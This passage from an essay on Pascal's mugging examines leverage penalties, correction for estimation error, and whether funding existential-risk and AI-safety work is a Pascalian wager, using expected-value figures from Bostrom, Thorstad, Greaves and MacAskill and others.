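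In the main example, Pascal expects the true probability to lie around 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimates have an error of three orders of magnitude. Russell reports that Pascal should then mark down an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225. This would protect him from a mugger offering a hundredfold return, but not a thousandfold one. An estimate of 10⁻²⁰ is probably too low, so he should mark it up by a factor of about 1,500. Pascal therefore resolves to turn down muggers who seem especially honest and to accept offers from the most suspicious-looking ones.

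The stated parameters do not give these figures. After an estimate of 10⁻¹², the middle of the range for the true probability is about 10⁻¹⁴·⁸, but the high end of the range pulls the average up to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Pascal should therefore raise the estimate slightly, and should lower only estimates above about 4 × 10⁻¹². The odd pattern of cutting high estimates and raising low ones remains, but it protects him less than Russell suggests. Even with a 225-fold cut, Balfour's Pascal would still give up his £2, because the expected value of the pint would fall only from a tenth of a life to about nine happy days.

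Allowing for error weakens the everyday argument more, because the difference Pascal is estimating there could favour either shop. Suppose the real differences in risk between such errands follow a bell curve centred on zero and are typically about 10⁻²⁰, which is worth two days of happy life, while Pascal's guesses are typically wrong by about 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses that one shop is safer by 10⁻¹⁷, almost all of that is error. The standard correction multiplies his guess by the square of the ratio of the typical real difference to the typical error, and that square is one in a million here. The corrected difference is 10⁻²³, which is worth about three minutes.

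Pascal can therefore accept that the shops differ in risk, perhaps by enough to matter, and still choose the one he likes, because following his hunch about which is safer would gain him almost nothing on average. This assumes that he has no good evidence about which shop is safer and that his starting expectations favour neither. The two stories don't have to balance exactly, and he doesn't have to depart from expected utility. Where he knows more, as with emissions from his car, the correction may not shrink the difference as much.

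### Is one person likely to matter so much?

Pascal can also dispute the numbers by arguing that large effects are improbable because they are large. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries this before the stranger arrives. He puts the mugger's chance of delivering *x* happy days at less than one in *x* million, so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then claims that 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same, and the expected total becomes infinite. Pascal can choose a probability that falls faster, but he admits that his only reason is to avoid that result.

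The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason. If *N* people's fates depend on a single decision, very few people can be the one who makes it. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore put the chance of being that decision-maker at roughly 1/*N*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It applies to Balfour's mugger, whose story makes one drinker responsible for ten quadrillion other people, but less strongly to Bostrom's, who offers all the happy days to Pascal himself.

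With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the penalty is 10⁻¹⁶, so the expected value of the pint is about one life before any other doubt, which is still a bargain at £2. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a character who calculates that the mugger is offering one life on average for five dollars. The character then haggles, and the mugger accepts a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. That smaller offer is five hundred times more probable, so it is also worth one life on average. To justify keeping his money, Pascal needs his other doubts as well. Multiplying by his one-in-a-billion credence in the plague reduces the value of the pint to less than two seconds of happy life.

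Yudkowsky mainly objects that a strict penalty can make someone impossible to convince. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), then tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who accepts the penalty still refuses, because no evidence that a human brain could take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. The same person would also have to reject a simple and well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

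The objection is much weaker at Balfour's stakes. Odds of 10¹⁶ to one are about the odds against any particular sequence of 53 coin tosses, yet anyone who watches 53 tosses comes to believe that one such sequence occurred. Yudkowsky himself thinks that even a future of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life poses no difficulty, because most of the improbability lies in being one of the few early humans on whom that future depends, and we can establish that by looking around the room.

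But the same point weakens the penalty. Pascal knows that he is alive early in human history, so he should ask only how likely he is to be the decisive person among the 8 billion or so now living. The pint then has an expected value of over a million lives if the plague is real, and about 25 days once he allows for his doubts about it. He can still refuse if he thinks the odds against the rest of the story, including the brewery, the laboratory and the unpaid bill, are more than 600 to one.

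Yudkowsky ends up favouring a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty, though he calls the problem wide open. The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* is sympathetic to extreme confidence that muggers are lying, but concedes that penalising large effects would not rule out all long-shot gambles.

The penalty barely weakens the everyday argument, because the argument doesn't require Pascal to believe that he is special. A character in Yudkowsky's post estimates that anyone alive today has at least a ten-trillionth of the total influence over the future. A ten-trillionth of 10¹⁶ lives is 1,000 lives. Spread over every waking minute of a 20,000-day life, that comes to about one happy day per minute, which is more than enough to outweigh a preference between supermarkets if Pascal can tell which choice is safer.

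## Is reducing existential risk a Pascal's mugging?

Some people choose charities and careers by their effect on the risk of extinction. Their case often starts from the same ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives that Balfour's mugger uses. In the paper that supplied the figure, Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives is 100 million lives. Thorstad opens *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* with this claim and sets out to show how such estimates become inflated.

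The pub offer uses the same calculation with a probability ten million times smaller. A reader who finds the offer absurd might decide that maximising expected utility is the wrong rule, or that most work on existential risk is unjustified. The first conclusion doesn't imply the second. Someone can reject the rule and still support much of that work, because some of it looks worthwhile without any appeal to the distant future.

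In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 0.1% or more, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. At those minimums, the spending lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and future people count for nothing, the expected saving is 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation between 2022 and 2024 saved one life per $5,500 on average. Mosquito nets cost less per life saved, but $12,500 is not an outlandish price for a life.

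Balfour does not draw the conclusion about existential risk either. In *Longtermism* (2021), a thousand-word introduction for beginners, he repeats the figure of ten quadrillion and sets out two objections. One is that nobody can confidently predict the far future or what will improve it. The other is that it seems callous to neglect people who are suffering now. Longtermists can reply that it is at least as callous to neglect future people, who are far more numerous and have no political power. The closest he comes to mentioning muggings is a footnote quoting the philosopher Peter Singer, who pledged a million-dollar prize to charity and preferred projects with much better odds of success than reducing extinction risk. Balfour ends by asking readers to evaluate longtermist proposals carefully, but an essay of this kind is meant to be neutral, so it reveals little about his own view.

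### Which probability matters?

People who work on AI safety sometimes reject the comparison with a mugging because they think the danger is large. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, replies that this is the wrong probability. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.)

Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley promises to make the coin land heads in return for a wallet. The victim thinks this almost impossible, but the stranger points out that the number of people at stake is ten times the odds against him. He adds that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, since the chance of hell is 50%. Thornley expects nobody to hand over a wallet. The chance of hell without payment is 50% whether or not the stranger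 is a fraud, and the victim needs to know how likely paying is to change the outcome.

The baseline risk still matters indirectly, because nobody can lower a one-in-a-billion risk by more than one in a billion. If Balfour's Pascal were certain the plague was coming, he would think the pint had a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it, and £2 would be a reasonable price for that.

Thornley believes that AI safety passes the test, because the outcome is still undecided and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI laboratory. The post gives no number, and the argument is weaker than it looks, because if everybody is that close to the powerful, the average person's share of influence over them is small. The case is stronger for people who work in the field or fund it.

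One reader replied that the stranger in the alley can only help or do nothing, whereas work on AI safety can also do harm. Most people in the field think that some respected projects increase the risk, but they disagree about which ones. A newcomer therefore needs to subtract the chance of causing a catastrophe from the chance of averting one. If the chance of averting one is three in a million and the chance of causing one is two in a million, the net chance is one in a million. If the newcomer can't tell which chance is larger, the problem is complex cluelessness, as it was with the two shops, and it would remain even if both chances were high.

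A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post separately argues that AI safety differs from a mugging because many small actions can add up to a significant change. This applies better to research than to the pub mugging, since a thousand researchers can usually achieve more than one. Pascal mostly doubts that the mugger's story is true at all, and a thousand drinkers each buying a pint would not make the brewery any more likely to have a vaccine laboratory.

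### How small is too small?

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), proposes one in a million as a benchmark. He argues that nobody should complain of a mugging when the probability is at least that high, because people routinely guard against risks that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still pay for simulator training, and pilots plan before each flight for an engine failing during take-off. Any one of these precautions probably prevents very few crashes, but most people admire the pilots who take them.

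Greaves and MacAskill make a similar comparison with seat belts, and with cycle helmets, which people wear against a risk of death of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride. Their $1 billion of spending on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is well above that level. But a single donor's $10,000 share of the billion lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, which Lewis gives as an example of a probability that does seem Pascalian. Greaves and MacAskill concede that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that low. The nearest example they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which prevents a death about one time in a billion. They suspect that our intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable, and they put more trust in the judgement that society should spend the billion.

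The 2025 forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seat belt sacrifices almost nothing, whereas a fanatic is willing to sacrifice a great deal. Wearing one is more like picking up a free lottery ticket. In the post's example, $100 million can buy either a one in a million chance of saving 10¹⁴ future lives or the certainty of saving 100,000 people now. The sure benefit is a billionth of the size of the prize, so the seat belt analogy holds if fastening one is about a billionth as bad as dying, and the author's intuition is that it isn't.

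But a billionth of a 20,000-day life is 1.7 seconds, about the time it takes to fasten a seat belt, so the two trades are similar in proportion. The objection is stronger if it is about the absolute size of the sacrifice, since nobody dies because a driver loses two seconds. Airline safety is a better comparison here because it uses money that could save lives elsewhere. The post's author defends ignoring tiny probabilities but still thinks the core case for longtermism holds. A chance of one in 100,000 seems too large to ignore, and a $10 donation can count as part of a much larger collective effort. The author would not fund a researcher who might lower the risk by one in 10²⁰.

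A commenter on Lewis's post suggests that the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. If a good statistical model of asteroid impacts supported a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, we should act on it. Pascalian probabilities, on this view, are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

This test can rank causes in the opposite order. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, while $100 spent on AI safety lowers existential risk by 10⁻¹². The asteroid estimate draws on decades of observation, but for AI they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence and rely on expert judgement. Lewis would rather reduce a poorly supported estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the result at face value. That seems right for an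 expected utility maximiser, who can account for the doubt only by adjusting the estimate.

### How large is the future?

Even a fairly large probability may not justify Bostrom's claim if the future is likely to be short. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts expected utility and argues that the value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on what happens afterwards. His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

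If someone lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount *f*, the gain is *fv*/*r*. The more dangerous later centuries are, the less we gain by surviving this one. This is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically important.

The same formula raises the value of the pint. When Pascal said he was 99% sure of a later extinction, the mugger divided the value of the future by a hundred, as if humanity would either last the full billion years or die out almost at once. If the risk is constant, extinction could come at any time. A 99% chance of extinction over ten million centuries implies a risk of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per century, so humanity lasts about 215 million years on average. That amounts to 2.2 × 10¹⁵ lives, which makes the pint worth about 2 lives instead of 0.1.

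A much higher constant risk has the opposite effect. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would last another six centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, the pint would then save 6 × 10⁻⁶ of a life, or about three hours. Pascal might still prefer that to an hour's pleasure for himself, but giving the money away would do more good. At $5,500 per life, and taking £2 as about $2.70, it would save roughly one two-thousandth of a life, or ten days.

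| Assumption about later extinction | Expected value of the pint | Compared with £2 spent on mosquito nets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a billion years, otherwise nothing (the dialogue) | 0.1 of a life | 200 times as much |
| Constant risk, 99% chance of extinction within a billion years | 2 lives | 4,400 times as much |
| Constant risk of about 1 in 500 per century | 10 days | About the same |
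| Constant risk of 1 in 6 per century | 3 hours | About an eightieth |

With a billion people, as the mugger assumes, an ordinary charity beats the mugger even by Pascal's own rule if existential risk is constant and above about one in 500 per century. With a steady population of 8 billion, the charity wins if the risk is above about one in 60 per century. At that population and a risk of one in six per century, the pint is worth about a day.

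Thorstad looks for ways that reducing existential risk could still have astronomical value if the risk is high. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value doesn't grow but the risk is cut by a tenth in every century, the gain is five-ninths of the present century's value.

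The most promising escape is the time of perils hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the high risk lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity is unlikely to survive until the risk falls, whatever anyone does today.

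Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the danger to pass, and finds none of them strong enough:

- **Humanity may become wiser.** Ord hopes for civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain at least a twentieth of the world's people, so even complete unity would make their governments value human survival at most twenty times more.
- **Richer societies may spend more on safety.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that risk will rise and then fall as they do. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, while people who fear extinction mostly blame new technology, including some that is meant to make us safer. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also direct them at the Earth.
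- **Humanity may settle other planets.** This would protect it from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 per century. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could follow the settlers.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will itself end the dangerous period. This is a large omission because people often expect AI to transform the world.

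The forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the argument works only for someone who is almost certain that existential risk will never fall close to zero. Suppose Pascal is unsure whether the risk is one in six per century forever or the much lower constant risk that makes the pint worth 2 lives. If he gives the lower risk a credence of even one in 4,400, the pint beats the mosquito nets. If he instead expects the risk to stay high before falling to the lower level, it must stay high for about 46 centuries for the nets to beat the pint. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that safety will come soon, but they don't justify near-certainty that it never will.

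Work on existential risk would still have value if the danger were permanent. With 8 billion people and a constant risk of one in six, reducing the risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save about 480 lives instead of 100 million. Spending Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save 480,000 lives, at about $2,100 each. That is cheaper than saving lives with mosquito nets, though nets would be cheaper if Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what the money achieves were three times too high. Thorstad concedes that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, and that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

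Pascal also has a reason to refuse the pint regardless of how long humanity will last. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, £2 given to AI safety lowers existential risk by about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is 27 times the reduction Pascal expects from the pint. Both would protect the same future, so the comparison stays the same however many lives that future contains.

Their estimate for pandemics gives a stranger result. They suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction by 1%, so £2 would reduce the risk by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. By Pascal's figure of one in a quadrillion, a pint from an unknown brewery is 200 times more effective than that. His figure was probably far too high, although it sounded like a dismissal.
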